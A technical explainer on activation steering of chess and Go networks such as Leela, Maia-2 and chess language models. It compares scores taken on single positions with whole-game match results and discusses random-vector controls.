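# Judging activation steering of chess and Go players by whole games and by single moves

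## What does it mean to steer a chess or Go player?

Activation steering changes what a neural network does while it runs, without retraining it. A network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To steer the network, a researcher adds a chosen list of numbers, a vector, to the activations of one layer, and the rest of the computation continues from the changed values. The weights (the parameters set by training) stay the same, so the network behaves as it originally did once the researcher stops adding the vector. Much of the literature on steering concerns language models, but in principle the method works on any network whose activations can be accessed. Chess and Go networks are practical to study because board games have scores.

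A researcher can give the edited network a single position and check whether it picks the intended move, or have it play whole games against an opponent and count the points. Checking single moves takes less time and compute and gives more precise results, but only whole games show how well the edited network plays from positions that its own moves led to.

### How the player picks a move

Today's neural chess and Go programs are largely based on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network, which takes a board position s and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The vector p holds a probability for every legal move and is computed by the policy network, or policy head. The number v is a forecast of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for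 a win, and is computed by the value head.

Search is a procedure wrapped around the network. It looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and the policy and value outputs tell it where to look. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program. KataGo starts each line of play at the current position and works down the tree, at every step following the move c with the highest value of

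PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √(total visits to all the moves here) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average forecast over the positions the search has reached so far below move c, P(c) is the policy network's probability for that move, and N(c) is the number of earlier lines that went through it. The search therefore explores moves that the policy network rates highly early on. As a move's visits increase, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on V(c). When the search reaches its limit, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

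One network can thus make several players. It can play its top policy move, which takes a single evaluation, sample a move at random according to the probabilities in p, try every legal move and play the one with the best value forecast, or search. The choice greatly affects strength, which chess players measure in Elo, a rating calculated from game results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how many points the stronger will score against the weaker. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. On a similar scale, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) rated the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine, at 2268 when it played its top move and at 1367 when it sampled from the same probabilities.

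Any result about an edited network is specific to how the player used the network to choose moves. If the player always takes the most probable move, a small change to the probabilities has no effect unless it changes which move ranks first. If the player samples its moves, even a small change slightly alters how often it plays some of them. If the player searches, the policy network only guides which moves it examines first, and the value forecasts can outweigh that guidance, so an edit that changes the bare network's top move may leave the player's move unchanged. This is an inference from how search works, but it fits Sandmann and colleagues' finding that, given enough search, Leela solves tactical puzzles that its bare policy network misses. The policy and value heads usually share the layers below them, though, so an edit in those layers can also change the forecasts.

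### Self-play and human records

Leela and KataGo learn by self-play. The program starts from random weights and plays against itself, with search choosing the moves. Training then pulls the policy network towards the visit counts that the search produced, and the value head towards the actual result of the game. AlphaZero's training does both by minimising a single quantity,

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

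where z is the result, π the visit proportions from the search, θ the weights and c a small penalty on large weights. Since search plays better than the bare policy, the policy network has a stronger player to copy in every round. It ends up strong on its own account: *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates KataGo's policy network, with no search, as competitive with top professionals.

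Other chess models learn to predict the moves in records of human games. Maia-2, from the University of Toronto, takes a position and the players' ratings and predicts the move that a person of that rating would make, mistakes included. Its successor, Maia-3, predicts the human's move in 57.1% of test positions, according to Monroe and colleagues, who built Maia-3 and a new network for Leela on the same architecture. Those two networks differ mainly in what they learned to copy. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million human games written out as text. The model only predicts the next character of the game record, without being given a board or the rules.

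This difference matters for steering. A model of human play can hold more chess knowledge than its moves reveal, because a blunder is sometimes the correct prediction. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest skill setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Retraining only the final layer raised best-move accuracy in the lowest skill band from 14.4% to 82.8%, so an edit has a lot of room to improve the model's moves. A self-play network probably has less room, because its training already aims at the best move, but Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's middle layers often favour the solution to a puzzle that its final output then drops.

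### The vector and where it comes from

The standard form of the edit is

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for language models, and Karvonen uses it for chess. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. A very large α disrupts the network, and Karvonen's model starts to produce illegal moves and random characters. Turner saw the same effect in a network that moves a mouse through a maze. Adding a vector at strength 1 drew the mouse to the top-right corner, but at strength 20 the network no longer chose actions coherently.

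The simplest way to get v is to take a difference of means, which is the average activation over one group of inputs minus the average over another group that differs in the property of interest. Karvonen did this with 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, using the activations between turns 25 and 35. The choice of activations to average affects how well steering works. When Ye and colleagues varied only this choice on three language models, steering succeeded 48% of the time with vectors built from the last state before the model answers, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers.

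A steering direction can also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a white pawn stands on c2. The probe's learned weights give a direction for that property, and adding or subtracting this direction changes the same component of the activations that the probe uses. Karvonen's best probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time.

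One can also work backwards from the output. Sandmann and colleagues wanted to change how much weight Leela puts on safety, so they needed a number for it. They took the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of the engine Stockfish, such as king safety and threats, and computed how much each term would change on average if Leela drew its move from its own probabilities:

Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)].

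The gradient of Δc with respect to the activations is the direction in which a small change to them raises Δc fastest. This gradient was averaged over positions from ordinary play and scaled to the typical length of the activation vector. A strength of −0.5 therefore pushes the activations towards less of the concept by half that length.

The remaining source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few feature vectors. In the notation of *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which applies the method to chess and Othello models, h ≈ Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ + b, where the dᵢ are fixed feature vectors and the fᵢ are mostly zero. Any dᵢ can serve as v. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labelled examples to find its features, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of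 Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) points out, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents. Jiao and colleagues use a variant on Maia-2. They multiply the active features for a concept by α and replace the original activations with the reconstructed ones. Apart from reconstruction error, this adds (α − 1)Σfⱼdⱼ to the activations, so the size of the change depends on the position, and a feature that is inactive there contributes nothing.

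Papers on steering also use two related techniques, activation patching and ablation. Activation patching replaces some of the network's activations with ones recorded on a different input, whereas steering adds a vector to the existing activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares the two directly in language models. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero, to see what the network does without it.

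### What the edit is for

Researchers have steered chess models for at least three purposes, and a score that suits one of them can be meaningless for another.

The most obvious purpose of steering is to change the player's skill. A good edit then makes the player stronger, or weaker if that was the plan, and the natural test is a match, which is how Karvonen tested a skill vector. On fixed positions, the nearest substitute is to evaluate the chosen moves with an engine. Engines express an advantage in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means that a side is about as well off as if it were a pawn up. The centipawn loss of a move is how far it falls short of the engine's best move. A centipawn matters less when a side is already far ahead. Jiao and colleagues convert centipawns into winning chances with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·cp)), on which an extra pawn lifts the chance of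 winning from 50% to 59% in a level position, but from 86% to 90% for a side already five pawns up. Their feature steering raised best-move accuracy in Maia-2's lowest skill band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features gave 16.3%. That is good evidence that the edit improves the moves in those positions, but it can't be converted into an Elo gain.

An edit may instead aim at style or priorities. Sandmann and colleagues pushed Leela away from safety, and the direct test of such an edit is whether Leela's moves become less cautious. Any change in strength is then a side effect, and a player that attacks recklessly on request has been steered successfully even if it loses more games. They scored their edit on puzzles because they suspected that caution was hiding solutions the network had already found. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. But as they note, the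 winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice or a forcing sequence, and such positions reward exactly the change they made, whereas most positions in a game have no winning sacrifice.

Another kind of steering, the board-belief edit, makes the network act as if a piece were missing or stood elsewhere, while the real board stays the same. Karvonen took positions in which the language model was about to move a certain piece, subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square, and sampled five new moves from the edited model. The edit counts as a success if the moves are legal on the imaginary board. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal there, against 40.5% without the edit, when most of the failures came from moving the deleted piece. The edit also reduced the share of moves that were legal on the real board from 99.9% to 85.4%. In one of Karvonen's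 positions, the edit deletes the player's own pawn on c2. Moving the queen from d3 to c2 is then sensible on the imaginary board but illegal in the real game, where the pawn still occupies c2.

A match score would be a poor way to judge that edit. The better the edit works, the more often the player may try an illegal move, and the match organiser would then have to call a forfeit or substitute another move. Karvonen wanted to know whether the network uses its internal record of the board when it picks a move, and the test shows that it does. The test does not measure playing strength.

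### One position and a whole game

In a test on fixed positions, someone chooses the positions beforehand. The edited network picks a move in each one, and the researcher marks the move. A bad move loses one mark but doesn't change which position comes next.

In a game, the edited player moves, the opponent replies, and the edited player must then move from the resulting position with the edit still switched on. After a few turns, the game has usually reached a position that was not in any test set. A one-position score is an average over a collection D of positions that the researcher picked, whereas a match score depends on a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which every position after the first depends on the edited player's earlier moves and on an opponent who is trying to win. Small failure rates also add up over a game. If a player had a 14.6% chance of making an illegal move on each turn,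 the rate for Karvonen's board edit, and the turns were independent, it would get through ten turns without an illegal move only about a fifth of the time.

Turner's maze experiment falls somewhere between the two. Turner computed the vector with the mouse on its starting square and then added it at every later square, so the edit had to work in situations other than the one it came from, and it often did. Unlike a chess or Go opponent, though, a maze does not respond to each move.

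Playing on also requires choosing which edit to apply, a practical problem that fixed positions can hide. Jiao and colleagues steer one concept at a time, such as a threat to a particular piece, and score each concept on positions where a program has already confirmed that the concept is present and that the best move deals with it. They also tune the strength of the edit separately for each concept and nearly every skill setting. In a game, no one sorts the positions in advance, so the player would need a rule for deciding at each move which features to amplify and by how much. The match score would then depend on the quality of that rule as well as the quality of the edit.

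## What do one-position tests of an edit measure?

Researchers have used at least five scores to compare a board-game network's output on fixed positions with and without an edit. Each score measures only one property of the output, so the same edit can look good on one score and useless on another.

### Scores for a single position

Move agreement is the share of positions in which the player's move matches a reference move:

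A = (positions where the player's move is the reference move) / (all positions).

Move agreement compares a player's move with a reference, which can be an engine's best move, the move a human played, or the move the researcher hoped to produce. The choice of reference can decide whether an edit counts as a success. An edit that makes Maia-2 play better will raise its agreement with an engine and probably lower its agreement with the weak players whose moves it learned to predict. The best-move accuracy that Jiao and colleagues report is move agreement with the engine's choice as the reference. Every miss scores zero, whether the move loses two centipawns or the queen, so an edit could correct many small inaccuracies, add a few serious blunders and still raise the score.

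A finer score uses the probability p that the policy network gives to the correct move. The log-odds of that move are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at a probability of 50% and falls without limit as p approaches 0. The effect of an edit is the difference between the log-odds with and without it. This picks up changes that are much too small to alter the network's first choice. Sandmann and colleagues give an example from Leela, in a position with a forced mate in two. They set to zero a single number in an attention head, a component that passes information between squares. The probability of the mating move dropped from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log-odds. A player that always takes the most probable move gets this position wrong either way. A player that samples its moves would find the mate about one time in seventeen before the change and one time in a hundred after it. Log-odds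 also leave out where the lost probability goes, which could be a sound alternative or a blunder.

A tactical puzzle is a position with one clearly winning line, often several moves long. Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if the network's top choice matches every move that the solver has to make, or if its moves end in checkmate. The puzzle solve rate covers a short stretch of play, but the opponent's replies are fixed in advance. It also doesn't measure how bad the player's position is after a failure. The other moves in these puzzles are much worse than the solution but don't necessarily lose, so a player that fails a puzzle may still have a decent position.

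Researchers usually score board-belief edits as Karvonen did, by the share of moves that are legal on the imaginary board. This score doesn't measure move quality, so a player that picked at random among the legal moves on that board would score 100%.

Edits to style need a different measure, the shift in concept preference. For each network, Δc is the expected change in a quantity such as king safety from the network's next move, and the shift is the edited network's Δc minus the unedited network's. It can show that a player has become more aggressive even if its top move never changes. But it covers only the position one move later, so a sacrifice that exposes the enemy king three moves from now may barely register. Many quantities are also zero in many positions, as a bishop score is on a board without bishops, and this pulls their averages towards zero by different amounts. Sandmann and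 colleagues therefore warn against comparing the sizes of different concepts' values.

### Deleting a piece from the network's board

Karvonen's board-belief edits in chess extend earlier work on Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip any enemy discs trapped between two of their own. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so changing one disc can change which moves are legal elsewhere on the board. According to Karvonen, Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules. They then trained probes to read each square's contents from the model's activations, used the probes to edit the model's internal record of the board, and confirmed that it played moves that were legal on the edited board.

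Li and colleagues succeeded only with non-linear probes, which don't supply a single direction to add. Nanda and colleagues later found that the model's activations distinguish "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white, and that linear probes based on this distinction were good enough to edit the board. These successes came from a model trained on randomly generated games, and the same techniques did poorly on a model trained on 132,921 games between humans. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small and used about 120 times as many games for chess.

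In chess, the edit did work on a model of human play. In the larger of Karvonen's two models, which has 16 layers, the share of moves that were legal on the imaginary board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. In the 8-layer model, it rose from 41.0% to 90.4%. Both starting figures are low because the edit always deleted the piece the model was about to move. If it had deleted a rook in a far corner instead, nearly all of the unedited model's moves would already have been legal on the imaginary board, and the score could hardly have risen.

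Even 92% doesn't show directly that the model treated the square as empty. A model that stopped moving the deleted piece but still treated it as an obstacle would mostly play moves that are legal on both boards. The informative moves are those legal only on the imaginary board, such as a queen moving onto the deleted pawn's square. In the published results for the 16-layer model, 14.6% of moves after the edit were illegal on the real board and 8.0% were illegal on the imaginary one, so between 6.6% and 14.6% were legal only on the imaginary board. Without the edit, such moves made up at most 0.1% of the total.

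The fall in real-board legality therefore includes the best evidence that the edit did what Karvonen intended, even though it looks like damage. Nearly half of the illegal moves, and possibly more, were illegal only because of the one piece that Karvonen had deleted. A general disturbance of the network would also produce illegal moves, but it would be odd for so many of them to be illegal only because of that piece.

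The legality score can miss side effects. Karvonen mapped a model's record of the pawns in one position before and after deleting the pawn on c2. That pawn disappeared from the map, but the other pawns also became less distinct. Such blurring lowers the score only if it leads to an illegal move among the five that Karvonen sampled. A legal but foolish move, such as one that leaves a pawn undefended, counts as a success.

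### Making Leela less cautious

Sandmann and colleagues' steering experiment started from what they call forgotten puzzles, which Leela's earlier layers solve but its final output gets wrong. To find them, they switched off the contributions of all layers after a given one and checked which move the network would choose. In their general set of 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles that Leela solves. This difference led them to suspect that caution in the late layers caused the wrong answers.

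The steering directions are based on 31 evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, counting separate versions for the player and the opponent. Each term has a middlegame, an endgame and a blended form, which makes 93 concepts.

Sandmann and colleagues averaged each gradient over 10,000 positions from games between computer programs. Leela keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each square of the board, and they averaged over all 64 squares as well. This gave them one vector of 768 numbers, which they added at every square. The edit therefore changes Leela's priorities across the whole board and can't single out a particular piece or threat. They didn't use any puzzles to make it.

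Sandmann and colleagues used puzzles to choose the steering strength. They tried twelve values, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, excluding zero. The best of twelve results is partly luck, so they split the puzzles at random into two halves, chose the strength on one half, and measured the solve rate on the other. They repeated this for 200 random splits. The rise in the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4% was measured this way, on puzzles not used to choose the strength. It came from steering against "opponent threats" at layer 13, which makes Leela put less weight on reducing the threats it faces, and no other concept or layer did better.

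That figure still relies on picking the best concept and layer after the fact, so they also chose both separately for each split, along with the strength. The solve rate was 92.3%, and the choice was "opponent threats" at layer 13 in 180 of the 200 splits. Luck in the selection can therefore explain very little of the gain. Both halves of each split consist of puzzles, though, so the procedure can't rule out that the edit helps only on puzzles.

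With the strength fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. The edit therefore corrected about 45% of Leela's wrong answers and spoiled about 1.5% of its right ones. At the same rates, the edit would cause more errors than it corrected on any set of positions where Leela already chose correctly more than about 97% of the time. The rates outside puzzles are unknown and probably less favourable, so the edit could gain four percentage points on puzzles and still make Leela's choices worse elsewhere.

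Sandmann and colleagues also tested the edit on 8,595 forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose its strength. It recovered 71.7% of them, which is good evidence that the vector carries over to new puzzles. The result is a poor guide to the edit's overall benefit, though, because unedited Leela fails every puzzle in the set, so the edit could only improve the score. The set also favours the edit because it includes only puzzles in which Leela gives each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played, so the difficulty lies entirely in the first move.

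The edit did more than restore solutions that earlier layers had already found. In the general set, it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and the published figures imply that these were nearly half of the 519 it gained. One plausible explanation is that the vector makes Leela more willing to attack in general.

Log-odds can show more closely where an edit takes effect. Steering at layer 2 towards moves that leave the enemy king more vulnerable worked almost as well as the best edit at layer 13. Leela solved 92.1% of the puzzles with the layer 2 edit, but failed 186 that it had solved before, compared with 129 for the layer 13 edit. Sandmann and colleagues tracked the correct move's log-odds from layer to layer in the 240 forgotten puzzles that the layer 2 edit recovered. About three quarters of the gain arose in the final layer. The edit had mostly stopped that layer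 from demoting the solution, which the solve rate alone could not show.

Sandmann and colleagues report no games by the steered network. The players in their tournaments are unsteered versions of Leela that stop at different layers.

### Recovering the best move in Maia-2

Jiao and colleagues chose their test positions even more selectively. They kept a position only if Maia-2 blunders at the lowest of its 11 skill settings, switches to the best move at some higher setting, and never switches back. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions from Lichess games met these conditions, and 71 of the concepts they had defined had enough such positions for a steering test.

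The sparse autoencoder they used for steering has 16,384 features. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well their activity separates positions with the concept from positions without it. They then amplified the top 1 to 20 features by a factor of 2 to 20, using training positions to choose both numbers. Best-move accuracy on held-out positions, in per cent, was as follows:

| Skill setting | Unedited | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified |
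|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 |

The gain shrinks from 28 points in the lowest band to about one point in the highest, partly because Maia-2 had less room to improve in the higher bands. At the lowest of the 11 settings, unedited Maia-2 is wrong in every position by construction, so an edit can't lower its accuracy there, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles. The lowest band combines that setting with the next one up, which must account for all of the band's 14.4% unedited accuracy. In the highest band, unedited Maia-2 was already right in nine positions out of ten, so the edit could have lowered its accuracy, but on balance it didn't.

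Jiao and colleagues also measured move quality at the settings where unedited Maia-2 gets a position wrong. Amplifying the concept features reduced the average loss from 225 to 161 centipawns and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 32.1%. The ignore rate, which is the share of moves that fail to deal with the concept according to a fixed rule, fell from 93.7% to 48.6%. If a piece is under threat, for example, the rule requires the move to relocate or defend it. Moving the piece to another bad square satisfies the rule, so a low ignore rate doesn't mean the moves are good.

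Jiao and colleagues also applied probes they had trained before steering to the edited activations. The probes could still detect the concepts, and their average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers take this to mean that the edit changed how Maia-2 uses the board information it already represents.

The improvement may be limited to positions where the amplified concept matters. In a companion experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's final layer for one concept at a time and tested each retrained layer on positions chosen for other concepts. The retrained layers did worse on average than the unedited model at skill settings of 1200 and above. Steering may do less harm than retraining, but the steering test cannot show this because it includes no positions where the amplified concept is irrelevant. They report no games played by the steered or retrained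 model.

### Random vectors as a control

Adding any large vector to a network's activations is likely to change some of its moves. If the unedited network chose the wrong move in every test position, some of those changes will produce the right move by chance, and the edit will look helpful whatever the vector's direction. Researchers therefore repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. If the intended vector does clearly better, they can rule out its size alone as the explanation.

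Sandmann and colleagues drew 50 random directions and put each through the same procedure as the concepts, including choosing the best strength on half of the puzzles. Comparing a concept vector at its best strength with a random vector at an arbitrary strength would unfairly favor the concept. Three of the four safety-related concepts beat the random vectors at every layer, with peak solve rates between 91.8% and 92.4%. The fourth, the safety of Leela's own king, helped only in the last layers and peaked at 90.9%.

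Random vectors are still a weak baseline. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance (the cosine of the angle is typically around 0.04), so adding a random vector barely changes the activations along any one direction that the network uses. If a vector beats random ones, its direction matters, but many other meaningful directions might do as well. Sandmann and colleagues found that vectors for several concepts with no obvious link to safety also beat the random vectors, though by less.

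The most troublesome alternative explanation is that the vector only makes Leela favour captures and checks. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general preference for such moves could solve many of them without changing how Leela treats risk. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 31 concepts is associated with particular types of move and compared this with how well steering on it worked. The two were moderately correlated, at 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the best solve rate. They also fitted a line to the 27 concepts outside the safety group. Three of the four safety concepts did better than the line predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. Move types therefore explain part of the effect but probably not all of it, which the test with random vectors could not show.

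In Maia-2, editing random features lowered the share of blunders from 52.5% to 47.3% and the ignore rate from 93.7% to 83.8%, so comparing the concept edit only with the unedited model would overstate the concept features' effect. But the random edit may be smaller than the concept edit, because most of the 16,384 features are inactive in any given position and a handful drawn at random will often add very little. The random edit does include the effect of replacing the original activations with reconstructed ones, which alone can change a move.

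A random vector can also make a failed edit informative. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe, with the numbers 1 to 9 standing for X's moves and 10 to 18 for O's. Probes on the middle layers identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for boards with X to move and boards with O to move. If the model relied on that direction to pick its move, strong enough steering should have switched its answer from one player's numbers to the other's. Nagar and Tan tried six layers and a range of strengths, but the answer never switched.

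That result alone could mean that the turn vector was too short or that a bug kept it from reaching the model. But random vectors of the same length did disrupt the output at extreme strengths, so edits of that size evidently reached the computation. The turn vector therefore failed because the model doesn't use that direction to choose its move, even though the direction is easy to read.

Nagar and Tan's activation patching results pointed to a later stage of the model. They built 100 pairs of tic-tac-toe boards that differed in the place of one piece and had different best moves, then copied activations from one board's run into the other's. When they patched layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs. Without the patch, it had played that move in only 10. Activations from an unrelated board carried over that board's move in only 12 cases. The same patch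 at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. The finding means that researchers can't infer from a probe's accuracy whether its direction will steer the player. It doesn't count against probes in general, because tic-tac-toe is far simpler than chess and Karvonen's probe directions did change a chess model's moves.

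## What happened when a steered chess model played whole games?

Karvonen tested his board edits one move at a time. In the same project, he produced a vector for playing skill, and his models played thousands of complete games with it applied. Most of the evidence on steering a chess model over whole games comes from this experiment.

### The skill vector

The game records given to Karvonen's two language models don't include the players' ratings, but predicting the next move well depends on knowing how strong the players are, because a beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen therefore looked for an estimate of strength inside the models. A linear probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a network of the same design with random weights reached 69.3%, so only part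 of that accuracy reflects something the model learned.

The main results used the difference between the model's mean activations on strong and weak players' games as the steering vector, rather than a vector from the probe. During play, Karvonen added a multiple of this difference to several layers at every character of the game record, with the same strength throughout the game. He computed the means only from turns 25 to 35, but reports that the vector worked at all stages.

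The opponent was always the engine Stockfish 16 at level 0, its weakest setting. Karvonen puts that level at roughly 1300 Elo, while *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) cites a range of 1350 to 1440. He let Stockfish examine 100,000 positions per move instead of giving it a fixed time, so that a faster processor would not make it stronger. Stockfish's evaluation decided any game still going after 90 turns. Each version of each model played 5,000 games from the normal starting position and another 5,000 from boards on which 20 random moves had already taken place. The match scores, in per cent, were as follows:

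| Model and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

From the normal start, adding the vector helped only a little, and subtracting it made the models play far worse. Without any edit, the 16-layer model's score fell from 69.6% from the normal start to 16.7% from random starts. Adding the vector raised the score from random starts to 43.2%.

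Over 5,000 games, chance alone should rarely shift the difference between two scores by more than two points. The larger model's gain of 2.7 points from the normal start is therefore probably real, but a change in the set-up had a larger effect. When Karvonen gave Stockfish a time limit instead of a position limit, the unedited model's score changed by about twice as much, to 64%. The gain of 26.5 points from random starts is too large to be plausibly due to luck.

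### Did the vector release unused ability?

Karvonen explains the random-start result by noting that the models learned to predict how a game record continues. A record that opens with 20 random moves looks like the work of very weak players, so the best prediction is more weak moves. To check this, he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it labelled 99.4% of them low skill. On this reading, the model was able to play better all along, and the vector overrode its low estimate of the players' skill.

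The same idea explains why the vector did so little from the normal start. The average rating in the training games is 1,690, which Karvonen considers higher than the models' own level, so when they predict moves in an ordinary game, they already play about as well as they can. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's blog post about the experiment, reports that the vector recovered about half of the performance lost after random starts. In the table, the larger model regained 26.5 of the 52.9 points it had lost, and the smaller one 15.6 of 33.9. Karvonen couldn't tell whether the vector didn't recover the rest because the models really do play badly in strange positions or because adding one vector is a crude way to steer.

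Jiao and colleagues offer independent evidence of unused knowledge in Maia-2. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, and changed the skill setting while keeping the position fixed. The probes' accuracy averaged about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point between skill settings, although move quality changed sharply. This makes Karvonen's explanation more believable but doesn't confirm it, because Maia-2 is a different network and Jiao and colleagues didn't use random starts.

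The 99.4% figure is weaker support than it looks. The probe has only two possible labels, and its training games contained nothing like 20 random moves in a row. If it happened to label any unfamiliar game "low skill", the result would be the same. The label does correctly describe the moves so far, since random play is very unskilled, but that doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose its next move. Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model didn't use the turn information that their probe could read.

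In Karvonen's case, though, steering did change the play, and a second vector worked nearly as well in the larger model. He built it from the probe's weights by subtracting the low-skill direction from the high-skill one. From random starts, it took the 16-layer model to 42.2%, against 43.2% for the vector made from averages, so that model's gain evidently doesn't depend on one way of computing the vector. The 8-layer model reached only 24.7%, against 31.3%. But both vectors rely on a contrast between strong and weak players' games, and those games differ in more than skill. For example, the weaker players have probably lost more pieces to blunders by turn 30, and they may have chosen different openings.

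A reader in an online discussion suggested that 20 random moves might leave one side winning by luck, which would pull every player's score towards 50%, so 43.2% could be close to a full recovery. Karvonen responded by having Stockfish play itself at different levels, with 5,000 games per match. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. Level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9 from the normal start and 72.8% after 20 random moves. The stronger level always played white, which may have helped it, but neither match showed scores moving towards 50% after 20 random moves. The steered model's remaining shortfall of 26 points therefore looks real.

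The test can't rule out that the random moves confused the model about where the pieces were. Stockfish works from the current position, whereas Karvonen's models have to reconstruct the board from the text, and small oddities in a text can matter a great deal. For example, game records mark a check with a plus sign, even though the position already shows it. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* found that without the sign, a chess language model had almost a 40% chance of ignoring the check and predicting an illegal move. A game with 20 random moves is unusual in many more ways than a game with a missing plus sign. Perhaps the vector restored strength by making the board easier to track.

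One argument against this explanation is that the vector is a difference between two sets of ordinary games, so whatever makes a record look ordinary should mostly cancel out. But weak players' games are messier than strong players' games, and a vector pointing away from messy games could help with both problems. Karvonen could have tested this by running his existing board probes on random-start games with and without the vector. If the probes were accurate in both cases, poor tracking of the board would be an unlikely explanation.

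A cleaner experiment would keep the position the same and vary only the moves that lead to it. For example, both sides could move their knights out and back several times before playing a normal opening, reaching a familiar position after a silly-looking start. If the unedited model played badly from there, the board probes stayed accurate, and the skill vector restored the model's play, Karvonen's explanation would be hard to reject.

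Some other results on random moves give him some support. In *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, HaileyStormC trained two chess language models, each about the size of Karvonen's larger one. One was a transformer, like Karvonen's, and the other used Mamba, an alternative design for processing long sequences. Both played against a small version of Leela, slightly weaker than Stockfish level 0. Twenty random opening moves cut the transformer's score from 71.2% to 42.4% and the Mamba model's from 74.9% to 45.6%. These falls are large but much smaller than the one Karvonen found.

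HaileyStormC credits cleaner data and the use of human games from Lichess, believing that Karvonen trained on games between copies of Stockfish. But Karvonen's paper says that his models also learned from Lichess games. A more promising explanation is that HaileyStormC kept only games that White won and in which White was rated at least 1300. If the models played White in the tests, as that choice suggests, nothing in their training would have led them to predict a loss for White, so they would have been less likely to follow a bad start with bad moves. This is an inference, and the projects also differed in opponent and training schedule.

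HaileyStormC also inserted 10 random moves at different points in the game. Both models did worst when the random moves came at the beginning, and the damage shrank as they came later. This fits a model that estimates skill from the whole record, since earlier sensible moves would raise the estimate. It could equally be because later random moves give the model time to build a winning position first.

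### How far the match scores can be trusted

Karvonen tried a range of strengths and layers and reports the best results. He doesn't report how many settings he tried or mention using a separate set of games for the final scores. If he had picked the best of 20 equally good settings by their scores over 5,000 games each, luck would have added about one point to the winner's score. That would be a large part of a 2.7-point gain but very little of a 26.5-point one.

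Karvonen lists a single best setting per model for adding the vector: a strength of 0.1 on layers 4 to 7 of the smaller model and on layers 11 to 15 of the larger one. He reports results for adding the probe-derived vector only in games from random starts. If he tuned both vectors on those games, the normal-start scores didn't influence the choice of settings, and better settings for ordinary games may exist.

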